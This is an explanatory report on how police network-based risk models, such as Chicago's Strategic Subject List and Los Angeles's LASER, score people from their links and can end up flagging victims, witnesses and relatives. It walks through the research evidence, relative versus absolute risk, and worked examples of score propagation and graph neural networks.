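# Guilt by association in network-based risk models: how victims, witnesses and relatives come to be scored as threats

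## What is a network-based risk model, and who are the bystanders?

A network-based risk model scores a person partly from their links to other people. Police forces use these scores to pick out, from the many thousands of people in their files, the few they think are most likely to commit or suffer a serious crime. Part of the score usually comes from the person's own history, such as past arrests. The rest comes from the people the files link them to: people arrested with them, people at their address, and people who were with them during a police stop.

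American writers treat these methods as a branch of "person-based predictive policing". At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND said that this kind of forecasting is far less common than forecasting where crime will happen. The best-known American examples come from Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County, Florida.

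### People as points, records as links

Analysts build a network from a table of pairs of people. *Policing the Connected World* (Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo, 2018), a guide published by the US Justice Department, gives an example with three people, Sara, Lee and Ned. The analyst enters one pair per row: Sara and Lee, Sara and Ned, Ned and Lee. Software then draws each person as a point and each row as a line, forming a triangle. A citywide network uses the same kind of table with far more rows.

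Every row needs a record that connects two people. When officers arrest two people for the same offence, the arrest report supplies a co-arrest link. The PSP *Guide to Social Network Analysis* (2018), from a federally funded programme that trains police analysts, also lists field interviews, traffic stops, gang intelligence, ballistics matches and informants as sources. Police Chief Magazine's *The Power of Social Network Analysis* adds jail records, mobile phones, social media and emergency contacts. The person a prisoner names as an emergency contact is likely to be a parent or a partner.

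In a 2017 article based on fieldwork inside the Los Angeles Police Department, the sociologist Sarah Brayne described how software links these records. The cards that officers fill in during a stop have space on the back for companions' names, and cameras photograph the number plate of every passing car. The software shows a person of interest at the centre of a web, with lines to siblings, lovers, cohabiters, co-workers, co-arrestees and people linked by a shared vehicle registration. Brayne called these people the "secondary surveillance network". People can be included without any police contact of their own, and officers can set an alert for the next time one of them deals with the police or another government agency.

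Some links are much weaker than others. Dempsey, in *Social Network Analytics in Policing and Security*, a primer for a British police ethics committee, points out that a "common address" may mean the same flat, block, street or postcode, because the software matches records loosely. A large American insurer's fraud-detection network flagged military bases as suspicious because soldiers filing claims from the same base shared an internet address, which the system classed as a sign of organised activity. Dempsey also notes that much police software records a link only as present or absent, so a shared prosecution looks the same as a shared workplace unless somebody checks the record.

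### Degrees

The degree of a link is the number of steps between two people. If A and B appear in the same arrest report, they have a first-degree link. If B also shares an address with C, then A and C have a second-degree link through B, even though they may never have met. Dempsey would ask for more evidence before treating C as an associate of A.

Networks grow quickly with each step. Gunnell, Hillier and Blakeborough (2016), in *Social Network Analysis of an Urban Street Gang Using Police Intelligence Data*, a study for the British Home Office, started from five young men in Manchester whom police had identified as having gang links. The researchers pulled six months of intelligence logs naming any of the five, noted everyone else in those logs, and then repeated the search for the new names. Two sweeps took them from five people to 137. The logs explicitly placed only 18 of the 137 in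 the gang, and one of the original five was not among the 18. Links that were not explicitly criminal, such as family, friendship and romance, connected 115 people; explicitly criminal links connected 45. (The two groups overlap.)

The Manchester researchers recorded the type of each link, including "perpetrated crime against". A victim could therefore enter the network the same way as an accomplice, though this study kept the label showing how they were linked. The study mapped a network without scoring anyone's risk, but it gives a fair idea of who could be included when a scoring method starts to use second-degree links.

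### Models, points and lists

The systems police use to rank people differ a good deal in how they select names from records, and it is easy to blame an algorithm for something an officer did by hand.

A learned statistical model derives its weights from past cases. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained on Chicago police records covering almost 644,000 people. The model uses 1,411 features to estimate a person's chance of becoming a shooting victim in the next 18 months. Some features count the person's own arrests and injuries. Others count events among their contacts, such as gun-possession arrests among first-degree neighbours in the past 180 days, or robberies suffered by second-degree neighbours in the past 90. Chicago's police had earlier used a simpler learned model, a regression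 on co-arrests, for their Strategic Subject List.

In a points scheme, people choose the weights. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme, gave five points each for a violent crime on a person's record, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. According to the National Academies record, this produced too many names to be useful, so the police department added one point for every police contact. Most of those points concern the person's own record, and associations count towards the score mainly through the gang label.

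Officers can also compile a list from what they know, without a formula. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo describe an organised version, the "group audit", in which police officers and outreach workers meet with researchers to name a city's street groups, their members and their feuds. A 2012 audit in New Haven, Connecticut, found 52 active groups, 21 of which were in conflict with another group. Less formally, somebody may simply pass along a name. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found people on the LASER list who had been informally referred and had no points.

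As that case shows, one list can mix methods, and Hollywood thought it debatable whether the Los Angeles and Pasco programmes were "true" prediction technologies. The method affects how much researchers can check when something goes wrong. They can test a learned model on cases that weren't used to train it, and they can at least recompute a points total. When an officer added a name from memory, they have little to check except the officer's reasons, if anyone wrote them down.

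### The score, the list and what police do with it

A score is a number assigned to a person. Making a list means deciding to treat everyone who scores above some cut-off, or everyone somebody has named, as a group. What happens to the people on the list is a separate decision that the score does not determine.

Heller and colleagues built on work to find men for READI Chicago, an experimental programme of preventive social services. They argue for using the predictions to offer services and warn against using them to target law enforcement, partly because a service does the recipient little harm if the prediction is wrong. In Los Angeles, bulletins for patrol officers featured the people at the top of the list. The bulletins were for "information only", and Brayne notes that being on the list did not amount to reasonable suspicion, the legal threshold for a stop, but officers found other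 grounds. One told Brayne that a man might get stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using a turn signal the next, "so that's two points" added to his score.

Chicago's list led to home visits by some officers and to street stops by others. Hollywood said the public widely took it for a "bad guy list", when it was mainly a list of likely victims.

### How often the prediction comes true

Four terms describe how well any such list performs. Suppose a police force scores 1,000 people, and ten of them are shot over the next 18 months. The model flags 20 people, including four of the ten who are shot.

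| | Shot | Not shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 974 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of everyone scored who experience the event (10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged people who experience it (4 in 20, or 20 per cent). Recall is the share of affected people whom the model had flagged (4 in 10, or 40 per cent). The 16 flagged people who come to no harm are false positives.

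Recall is worse in real data. Heller and colleagues tested their model on 327,181 people, with a base rate of 0.9 per cent. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 83 became shooting victims, a precision of 16.6 per cent. That is 19 times the base rate, which is impressive for so rare an event, but the other 417, or five in every six people flagged, were false positives. Recall was 2.9 per cent among the victims the model had scored and 2.0 per cent among all 4,244 victims in the city, because a third of them had too little police contact to get a score. A longer list catches more victims but also flags more people wrongly. Among the top 4,244 people, recall for the whole city rises to 11.5 per cent and precision falls to the same figure.

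All of this depends on which event the model predicts. Heller and colleagues chose victimisation because police records capture it fairly completely. Arrests are a much poorer proxy, or measured stand-in, for who fired the gun. In the early 2010s fewer than 10 per cent of Chicago's non-fatal shootings led to an arrest, and some arrests are of the wrong person. If a model trained to predict arrests predicted a wrongful one, that would count as a correct prediction.

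### Who counts as a bystander

In this report, a bystander is someone who is flagged because of a link but is not responsible for the conduct that caused concern. Bystanders are usually victims, witnesses, relatives or acquaintances. Being a bystander is different from being a false positive. If the Chicago model flags someone who is then shot, the prediction was correct, but that person may still be a bystander. A person with a long record of violence who happens not to be involved in any for 18 months is a false positive but not a bystander.

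The definition is clear but hard to apply to real files, partly because people's roles change from record to record. A man can be the victim in a March report and a suspect in one from June, an overlap that criminologists have studied at length. The Chicago model includes people with a single arrest and people with no arrests who have twice reported being a victim. It links two people arrested for the same incident, and also links a victim to the person arrested for harming them. Yet the victims it correctly flags are usually already known to the police. Future victims in its top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, against 0.2 for the future victims it ranked lower. It would be wrong to call them all bystanders, but also wrong to call them all offenders, because an arrest records only a suspicion.

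A second difficulty is that nobody has ruled on whether these people are responsible for anything, and a prediction does not establish guilt or innocence. Some of the 119 people in the Manchester network who were not recorded in the logs as gang members may have been members the police had missed. Gunnell and colleagues said only that people in the network were not necessarily gang members and were potentially at risk from the association. Dempsey calls such people "peripherals" and doubts that a network connection alone justifies investigating them, but allows that they may be the very people a safeguarding visit would help.

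It can be hard to tell whether someone was listed "because of a link". A person may have a cousin in a gang and also three arrests for robbery, and the arrests alone might have put them on the list. To show that the link put them there, someone has to recalculate the score without it. That is possible with a model or a points scheme if the agency has kept the data. With an officer's list, the answer usually depends on what the officer remembers.

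### Two meanings of "guilt by association"

In its older meaning, "guilt by association" expresses the objection that people should answer for what they do and not for the company they keep. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), a case about a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. It held that a person does not become liable merely by belonging to a group some of whose members committed violence. For membership to create liability, the group itself must have had unlawful goals, and the person must have specifically intended to further them. The Court quoted an earlier opinion that called guilt by association "a philosophy alien to the traditions of a free society". The principle has exceptions. As the encyclopedia entry *Guilt By Association* points out, members of a criminal conspiracy can be guilty of what their fellow conspirators do.

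Those cases fit police scoring imperfectly. They concern people who chose to join a group, and a sister or a shooting victim made no such choice, which if anything makes their complaint stronger. But the cases forbid liability and punishment, and an agency can reply that a score is neither, though the strength of that reply depends on how it uses the score.

Computer scientists also use "guilt by association" as the name of a class of algorithms. Koutra, Ke and colleagues (2011), in *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches*, introduce it with the example of a man called Smith, who has done nothing himself but has several friends who have committed petty thefts. Most people, they write, would not be surprised if Smith were "a hardened criminal". The algorithms start from a few known cases and pass suspicion along the links to everyone else, so "score propagation" is a plainer name for them.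 They are mainly used in accounting fraud, calling-card fraud and computer security, and *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (2014) adds the detection of malicious software. Neither the Los Angeles points scheme nor Heller and colleagues' Chicago model belongs to this class, though the Chicago model does use the records of a person's contacts.

Random walks, a widely used group of these methods, are based on the assumption that members of the same class tend to link to each other, which *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020) states explicitly. Whether this is true of people in police files is a factual question, and the answer may depend on the kind of link.

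## Why would a person's contacts predict anything?

The case for scoring people by their contacts comes mainly from research on shootings, much of it by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos. He and his colleagues mapped co-arrest networks and marked the gunshot victims on them. According to a summary by Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo, 85 per cent of gunshot victims in one high-crime part of Boston belonged to a network of 763 people, about 5 per cent of the local population. In Chicago, a co-arrest network of about 5 per cent of the city's residents included 70 per cent of the people who survived a shooting over a five-year period.

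Victims also cluster inside these networks. In East Palo Alto, a Californian city of about 30,000, victims tended to be linked to another victim directly or within a few steps, while whole parts of the network had no victims. In Boston, people directly linked to a gunshot victim had a 25 per cent higher probability of becoming one. In Chicago, the probability rose by 57 per cent with each step closer to a victim.

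Most victims may be in the network even though few people in the network become victims, so readers can easily mistake the concentration figures for a member's risk of becoming a victim.

### Shootings in Chicago, 2006 to 2014

Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, built a co-arrest network from the records of 462,516 people arrested in Chicago over eight years. They studied its largest connected group, 138,163 people all linked by chains of co-arrests. Of these, 82 per cent were male, 76 per cent were Black and 26 per cent were gang members. The group included 9,773 gunshot victims, about two-thirds of all those in the police data, but 93 per cent of its members were never shot.

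The researchers borrowed their method from the study of epidemics. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events nearby. In outline, a person's risk on a given day is:

risk = seasonal background + the sum, over earlier victims in the network, of (closeness of the link × recency of the shooting)

The fitted model traces each shooting either to the background or to an earlier victim, whom the researchers call the "infector". It traced 63.1 per cent of the 11,123 shootings to an infector. Half of these victims were shot within 83 days of their infector, Green and colleagues reported in a presentation of the work. Most chains were short, averaging 2.7 people, though the longest had 469.

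They also tested how well the model predicted shootings. For each day, they took the 1 per cent of the network (1,382 people) that the model ranked at highest risk and counted how many of the shootings had a victim in that group. The total was 475 when the model used only age, sex, neighbourhood and similar facts, 589 when it used only contagion, and 728 when it used both. So information about a person's contacts improves predictions based on demographics, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence for network-based scoring.

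In this research, though, a person's contacts predicted injury. Green told Communications of the ACM that the team had studied "who was getting shot", not who was shooting. Chicago's police used the same line of research in their Strategic Subject List.

### The British studies

Paolo Campana, a criminologist at Cambridge, has led similar work in Britain. In 2026 he, Noemi Corsini and Cecilia Meneghini published an analysis of more than 200,000 records from the Cambridgeshire police, covering March 2018 to October 2021. They linked two people whenever the police had recorded both as suspects in the same crime. According to the University of Cambridge, each additional co-suspect raised a young person's likelihood of becoming a victim of violence by 7 per cent, and of suffering a knife injury by 11 per cent. The likelihood of being suspected of an offence rose more, by about 30 per cent for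 violent crime and 19 per cent for knife violence.

Most young suspects had between one and three such links. The top 5 per cent typically had more than seven, and they were almost five times as likely to carry knives as the average young suspect. Police Professional's *It's who they know* (2026) reports that connections predicted serious violence better than a young person's own offence history did.

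There are two reasons for caution about the offending figures. The study covered people aged 10 to 18 whom the police already knew (Institute of Criminology, 2026), so the percentages do not apply to children in general. A group assault can also create both the links and the violence being compared, because five boys suspected of the same attack each gain four co-suspects and a violent offence. It is unclear from the university's summary whether the researchers counted only links that came before the offence. If they did not, group assaults could account for some of the 30 per cent. This problem affects the victim figures less, because being stabbed does not make anyone a co-suspect.

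Other British data look rather different from Boston's or Chicago's. Bailey, Harinam and Ariel (2020), in *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime*, mapped 7,044 knife attacks in the Thames Valley, west of London. Nearly two-thirds of the disconnected groups in their network were pairs of one attacker and one victim. Fewer than 1 per cent of the incidents involved a victim retaliating against the attacker. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Bailey and colleagues linked attackers to their victims, while the American researchers linked people arrested together. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that every place has one big network through which violence spreads. The Youth Endowment Fund lists a project by Campana's team using London data as ongoing.

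All the predictive results so far come from co-arrests or shared suspicion. Neither the Chicago nor the Cambridgeshire researchers linked people because they lived together, were related or used the same car. An agency that scores those links needs separate evidence that they predict anything.

### A large increase in a small risk

A relative risk compares one group's risk with another's, while an absolute risk is the chance that the event happens at all. To put the studies on one scale, suppose an invented starting figure of 100 people in every 10,000 who would ordinarily come to harm over some period. The published increases would change that number as follows.

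| Difference between the groups | Increase in risk | Harmed, per 10,000 | Unharmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 9,900 |
| One more co-suspect, any violence (Cambridgeshire) | 7% | 107 | 9,893 |
| One more co-suspect, knife injury (Cambridgeshire) | 11% | 111 | 9,889 |
| Direct link to a gunshot victim (Boston) | 25% | 125 | 9,875 |
| One step closer to a gunshot victim (Chicago) | 57% | 157 | 9,843 |

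If the increases from each link multiply, having seven more co-suspects would raise the number of victims of violence from 100 to about 161. That is a real difference, but more than 98 per cent of the group would still be unharmed.

Even a very large odds ratio can mean a small absolute risk. In an earlier study of organised crime in the Thames Valley, Campana found that people who had attacked someone in a criminal network had 479 times the usual odds of becoming victims of violence themselves, as Forensic's *Gang Study* reported. If one person in 10,000 would ordinarily suffer such an attack, 479 times the usual odds would mean a risk of about 4.6 per cent. The researchers attributed the size of the ratios partly to limited data.

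In the Chicago study, the daily top 1 per cent included about six and a half times as many victims as a random 1 per cent would have. But 728 victims over some 3,000 days is roughly one every four days, from a list of 1,382 names. On any given day, a person on the list had about a 1 in 5,700 chance of being shot, against 1 in 37,000 for the network as a whole. Someone who stayed on the list for a full year at that rate would face a risk of about 6 per cent. That is a frightening risk, but about 94 in every 100 such people would not be shot that year.

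Likewise, adding contacts to demographics raised the recall of the Chicago predictions from 4.3 to 6.5 per cent, a relative improvement of 53 per cent.

### Influence, similarity and shared surroundings

People who are linked can come to the same harm for different reasons. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, and list reasons why Ian might say yes. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because both like thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying.

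The same explanations could apply to shootings. One is influence, as when a man gets shot, his friend goes looking for revenge, and the friend gets shot too. Another is similarity, which network researchers call homophily. Two men who already carried guns chose each other as partners, and each would have run much the same risk alone. The third is shared surroundings, as when both men live on a street where a rival group comes to shoot at whoever is outside.

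There is some evidence that contacts influence a person's behaviour. *A Within-Individual Examination of the Predictors of Gun Carrying During Adolescence* followed young men and compared each with himself at different times. They were more likely to carry a gun when their peers did and when they had been exposed to gun violence. This comparison rules out a fixed trait such as recklessness as the explanation, but a change of friends or neighbourhood could still explain the result.

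There is also evidence for similarity. *Extremists of a feather flock together*, a study of Islamist extremists in the United States, found that people were more likely to offend together if they belonged to the same terrorist group or came from the same country.

These explanations can all be true at once, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose that nobody influences anybody. Joey's jump suggests that he is a thrill-seeker. His friendship with Ian suggests that Ian is one too, since thrill-seekers befriend each other, and thrill-seekers tend to jump. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's without having caused it. Adjusting for Ian's own past jumps and everything else on file does not solve the problem unless the file captures either all the traits that affect whether people jump or all those that affect whom they befriend. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, in general, observational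 network data cannot separate influence from hidden similarity without strong assumptions, even if analysts collect more data of the same kind.

Police files are unlikely to be complete in that way, because an arrest record has no field for most of the things that bring two people together. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) shows why missing information matters, using the example of two college students who both gain weight after becoming friends. Both had recently been injured, and the injuries had brought them together as well as changing their weight. Someone who didn't know about the injuries could mistakenly conclude that one student had influenced the other.

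An experiment would settle whether influence or similarity explains why a man's risk rises after his partner in crime is shot, but researchers can't arrange shootings. They can instead compare the partner with someone who is just as similar to the man but has no way to influence him, perhaps a former partner who has moved abroad. If the man's risk follows the shooting of his current partner much more closely than that of his former partner, the difference is probably due to influence.

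Green and colleagues concluded that similarity and confounding were not enough to explain the Chicago pattern, and the timing gives them some support. A lasting trait would not make a man's risk jump after his friend's shooting and then fade over the following months. But a feud would, and two men on the same side of a feud can both be shot without one shooting causing the other. The safest reading is that the model could connect 63.1 per cent of shootings to an earlier one, and that the share caused by an earlier one may be smaller.

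### What this means for blame

Why a person's contacts predict risk may not matter much when the aim is to find people in danger. *Social Network Exposure to Commercial Sexual Exploitation and Risk of Harm* found that young people who knew someone who had been sexually exploited were nearly three times as likely to have been exploited themselves. The pattern held for family as well as friends, and for young people with few other troubles in their past. A social worker could use that finding without knowing its cause, and would not conclude that the young people had done something wrong.

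If contacts predict risk because of influence, a person's risk has risen because of something that someone else did or that happened to someone else. If the reason is similarity, the link is a proxy for a trait that only some of the linked people have, and the score cannot distinguish them from the rest. If it is shared surroundings, the score partly reflects conditions in the area. In all three cases, an agency needs evidence of a person's own conduct to say that the person is responsible for violence. Police Professional gives the example of a teenager new to police records who is linked to six adults with histories of organised crime. The links raise the estimate of the teenager's risk, but they cannot show what the teenager intends.

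The cause also affects what the police can achieve. Restraining Joey protects Ian too if Joey influences him, but leaves Ian in as much danger as before if the two are merely alike.

### Victims who are also suspects

The main defence of putting victims on a list of dangerous people is that victims and offenders are often the same people. In data from Cambridgeshire, nearly one in four young victims of crime had also been a suspect in a separate offence, according to the University of Cambridge. Among young people with knife injuries, the share was nearly 60 per cent.

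Bailey and colleagues review criminologists' two main explanations for the overlap. Being a victim may make a person more likely to offend. A study of young people in Switzerland found that victims afterwards expected to feel less shame or remorse about committing an offence. Alternatively, something else, such as low self-control or a dangerous environment, may lead to both victimisation and offending. The puzzle is much the same as with Ian and Joey, except that both events now involve one person.

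The size of the overlap between victims and offenders depends heavily on which offences are counted. Bailey and colleagues found 6,896 victims and 7,231 offenders in four years of Thames Valley knife crime, but only 610 people who were both, or 8.8 per cent of the victims. When they counted any earlier offence on record, the figure was 39.8 per cent among the victims they could match to an attacker. In Chicago the overlap is partly a product of the method, because the co-arrest network included only people who had been arrested.

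A victim's name on a list does not prove that the list is wrong, but the overlap between victims and offenders does not justify treating any particular victim as an offender. In Cambridgeshire, about 40 per cent of the injured young people had no recorded suspicion against them, and the rest may have been suspected of something far less serious than a stabbing. In the Thames Valley, four years of police knife-crime records contained nothing to support labelling 6,286 of the 6,896 knife victims as knife offenders.

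## How does an algorithm turn a link into a score?

A designer can turn a person's links into a score by counting them, giving a classifier measures of the person's place in the network, passing scores from neighbour to neighbour, or training a neural network on the neighbours' records. The choice affects which bystanders get a score and how high it is.

### Counting links to homicide victims

Chicago's police started with a count. The Illinois Institute of Technology built version 1.0 of the model behind the Strategic Subject List, which the police piloted in 2013. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, describe how it worked. The model had only two inputs:

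- First-degree links: how many people the subject had been arrested with who later became homicide victims.
- Second-degree links: how many later homicide victims had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees, though not necessarily with the subject.

The model added up each kind of link over the previous five years, giving recent links more weight. It then fitted a quadratic curve, which means that each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. In outline, for one kind of link:

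risk compared with the public = a + b × links + c × links²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1, b is 2 and c is 3. A person with one link then has 6 times the public's risk, a person with two has 17 times, a person with ten has 321 times, and a person with 20 has 1,241 times. At 20 links, the squared term produces most of the figure, and hardly anyone has that many links, so there are few real cases to check it against. Something like this happened in Chicago, where early tests put some people's odds of becoming a homicide victim over two years at thousands of times the general public's. Saunders and colleagues attribute such figures more to the curve than to any real danger of that size. The designers capped the score at "500+".

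The score predicted whether the subject would be killed, not whether the subject would kill anyone. Neither input recorded whether the subject had ever hurt anybody, and the subject's own record did not count apart from the arrests that created the links. If two men had each been arrested once with the same friend, and that friend was later killed, both would get the same score from that link, even if one had no other arrests and the other had 30.

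Few people had any such links. The police file held 873,281 people with arrest histories, and 17,754 of them, about 2 per cent, had a first- or second-degree link to a homicide victim. The 426 people who ended up on the list averaged 1.2 first-degree links and 7.3 second-degree links. So about six in every seven of their links ran through a third person, to a victim they might never have met. They also had long records, averaging about 19 arrests each, but the model did not use that fact. (The list was not purely the model's work, because police staff reviewed the names and changed some of them.)

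Researchers are still proposing similar scores. According to the University of Cambridge, the Cambridgeshire researchers argue that co-offender data could lead to a new "scoring system" for teenagers. It would aim to direct police and social services to those "most likely to act violently". This prediction differs from Chicago's, though the link is similar.

### Network measures in a classifier

A simple count of links gives a man on the edge of a network the same score as a man in the middle who has the same number of links. Shaabani, Aleali and colleagues (2015), in *Early Identification of Violent Criminal Gang Members*, tried to use more of the network's structure. The team, from Arizona State University and the Chicago police, took 64,466 records of gang-related arrests from August 2011 to August 2014, of which 4,450 were for violent offences. They linked people who had been arrested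 together, which produced a network of 9,373 people and 17,197 links.

The researchers turned each person into a row in a table and each measure, or feature, into a column. Some of the features look like this:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Violent contacts | How many of the person's co-arrestees have a violent offence on file |
| Majority at two steps | Whether violent people are a minority of direct contacts but at least half of everyone within two steps |
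| Closeness | How few steps separate the person from the network's violent people |
| Fragment size | How big the largest remaining piece of the person's network would be without them |
| Tipping | Whether the person would "turn" violent if everyone with, say, three violent contacts did so, and their contacts then followed the same rule |

Other columns recorded where the person had been arrested and how much time passed between arrests. Race, ethnicity and gender were left out.

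A classifier is a model that learns from past cases to sort new ones into groups, here "violent" and "not violent". The best classifier was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their votes. It reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.78. Features describing the network contributed most to its predictions. The researchers also tested each group of features alone, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Features of the wider network scored 0.72, those of the person's near neighbours 0.63, places 0.21 and timing 0.03.

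Those results held only when the researchers assumed that the whole network was known. To score a man, they hid his violent offences but left everyone else's visible, along with all his links from the full three years. If two men were arrested together for one robbery, the test would hide the first man's robbery but leave his link to the second man and the second man's record of the same robbery. The classifier can then infer the hidden robbery from the accomplice's record. This is much easier than predicting a crime that hasn't happened yet, and it probably accounts for some of the 0.89.

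Shaabani and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the network grew month by month from February 2013 as new arrests came in. In the first two months, more than 40 per cent of the people and links were missing. Precision and recall both fell. The researchers expected real performance to fall between the two tests, since police also learn about links from informants, patrols and social media.

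Even in the harder test, the classifier averaged more than twice the precision and three times the recall of the "two-hop heuristic", a rule of thumb that police were using. The version in the experiment listed everyone with no violent offence on file who was within two steps of a homicide victim. It was a weak baseline because it came from the Boston research on who gets shot, while the experiment measured how well it found people who would commit violence.

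The researchers also tested a list of everyone with a past violent offence, which had a higher F1 score than the classifier. But the list was long, with between 1,813 and 3,571 false positives every month. The classifier's main advantage was that it gave the police a much shorter list.

### Passing scores from person to person

Score propagation, which passes suspicion outward from known cases, is easiest to follow in a small invented example. There are six people:

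- D, a convicted shooter
- V, the victim
- W, a witness
- S, V's sister
- F, a man once arrested with D over cannabis
- U, a man with two robbery arrests and no links to any of the others

The file links D to V, D to W, V to W, V to S, and D to F. D's score stays at 1, and everyone else's score is half the average score of the people they are linked to. The others all start at 0, and the computer repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing.

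F has one neighbour, D, so F's score in the first round is half of D's 1, or 0.50. W has two neighbours, D at 1 and V at 0, which average 0.50, so W gets 0.25. V has three neighbours, D, W and S, whose average is a third, so V gets 0.17. S has only V as a neighbour, and V was still at 0 when the round began, so S stays at 0. In the second round, S rises to 0.08, half of V's score. V's score also raises W's a little, and W's in turn raises V's.

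| Round | D | F | W | V | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |

After the fifth round, the scores no longer change at two decimal places. The man with the cannabis arrest ranks as the most suspicious person after the shooter, followed by the witness, the victim and the victim's sister. The man with two robbery arrests has the lowest score. The victim has a score because the shooter shot them, and the sister has one because she is related to the victim.

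These people enter the calculation because the file treats every kind of link alike. Chicago's version 1.0 used only co-arrests, so only F would have been linked to D, and that link would have counted only if somebody later killed D.

Published algorithms use more careful arithmetic. Koutra (2015), in *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs*, a doctoral thesis, explains a formula that dates from 2011 and approximates a method called belief propagation:

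[I + aK − c′A] b = φ

The terms are easier to follow for one person at a time:

(1 + a × number of links) × final score = starting score + c′ × sum of the neighbours' final scores

- φ is the list of starting scores. Zero means that nothing is known about the person, a positive number means suspicion, and a negative number means evidence of innocence.
- b is the list of final scores, which the computer has to find.
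- A is a table of links, with a 1 wherever two people have a link and a 0 elsewhere.
- K is a table holding each person's number of links. (Koutra calls it D, which here is the name of the shooter.)
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves each person's own score in the sum.
- a and c′ are constants that depend on a single number, h, the assumed strength of the resemblance between neighbours: a = 4h²/(1 − 4h²) and c′ = 2h/(1 − 4h²).

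If h is 0, links carry no information and everyone keeps their starting score. If h is 0.1, a person whose only neighbour is certainly guilty has a 60 per cent chance of being guilty, instead of the neutral 50. Koutra compares the process to coloured dye spreading from known cases, which "taint their neighbors".

The term containing a keeps V's score from raising itself through S. In the simple averaging rule, S has a score only because V has one, yet S's score then raises V's slightly, as if it were new evidence.

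Applied to the same six people with h at 0.1, the formula gives a different order. The second row shows each score as a share of D's final score:

| Method | F | W | V | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the neighbours' average | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Koutra's formula, h = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |

The victim and the witness now share second place, ahead of the man with the cannabis arrest, although nobody in the example has behaved any differently. Averaging gives lower scores to people with many harmless neighbours, who dilute D's influence. Koutra's formula adds the neighbours' scores, so V and W, who are linked to D and to each other, gain points from both links. A designer choosing between the two rules would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether a victim is scored as more dangerous than an old acquaintance.

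The formula also rests on the assumption that neighbours resemble each other. Koutra notes that the opposite can be true, as on a dating site where talkative people prefer quiet ones, and h can be negative to allow for that. A link between a shooter and the person he shot arguably also joins unlike people. But the formula has one h for the whole network, so an h that is positive for co-arrests is also positive for shootings.

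### Learning from the neighbours' records

Score propagation sends only suspicion along a link. A graph neural network sends the contents of the record. As *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each layer of such a network combines a person's own features with those of their neighbours and then transforms the result. One common version works roughly like this:

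new record = f(W₁ × own record + W₂ × average of the neighbours' records)

Here a record is a list of numbers, f is a simple non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The computer sets the weights by adjusting them until the final scores match the known cases as closely as possible. After one layer, a person's record includes information from their neighbours. The second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours, which the neighbours' records already contain.

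Shaabani and colleagues' classifier could use "violent contacts" only after someone had defined it as an input column. A graph neural network can learn from the data which facts about a person's connections matter. *Beyond Parents* (2025) used one to predict who would finish university, from a network linking people in the Netherlands to their households, extended families, schools and neighbourhoods. Predicting graduation is fairly harmless, but the same technique would also work for predicting arrest from the same relatives.

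In a more recent example from banking, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, scored Indian bank accounts for the likelihood that they belonged to money mules, people who pass on criminals' money through their own accounts. Some mules take a cut, but others never learn what their account was used for. Investigators had confirmed 2.6 per cent of the 94,063 accounts in the data as mules.

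The model uses data up to three steps out from each account. The first step covers the account's own transactions, address and postcode. The second adds the people and businesses at the other end of those transactions, and any other accounts at the same address or postcode. The third adds the activity around them. The model learns separate weights for each kind of link and also uses the account's own history, such as when it was opened and how money moved through it. To keep the test fair, the researchers kept only data recorded up to a date just before each mule was flagged.

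Ahmad and Deodhar held back 14,110 accounts for testing, including 373 mules. Their graph neural network flagged 405 accounts, of which 337 were mules and 68 were false alarms, a precision of 83.2 per cent and a recall of 90.3 per cent. Three simpler models, which used summaries of the same accounts' histories but no information about neighbours, did worse overall. The one they judged best found 222 mules, with 58 false alarms. But a bank with time to check only 100 accounts would have done better with one of the simpler models, because 99 of its 100 highest-scoring accounts were mules, compared with 92 for the graph neural network.

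Ahmad and Deodhar think links are part of the most likely explanation for the 115 extra mules, but this isn't certain. The graph neural network was also given the order of each account's transactions, which the summaries left out. Changing how many neighbouring records the model sampled made about as much difference to its ranking as the gap between it and the simpler models.

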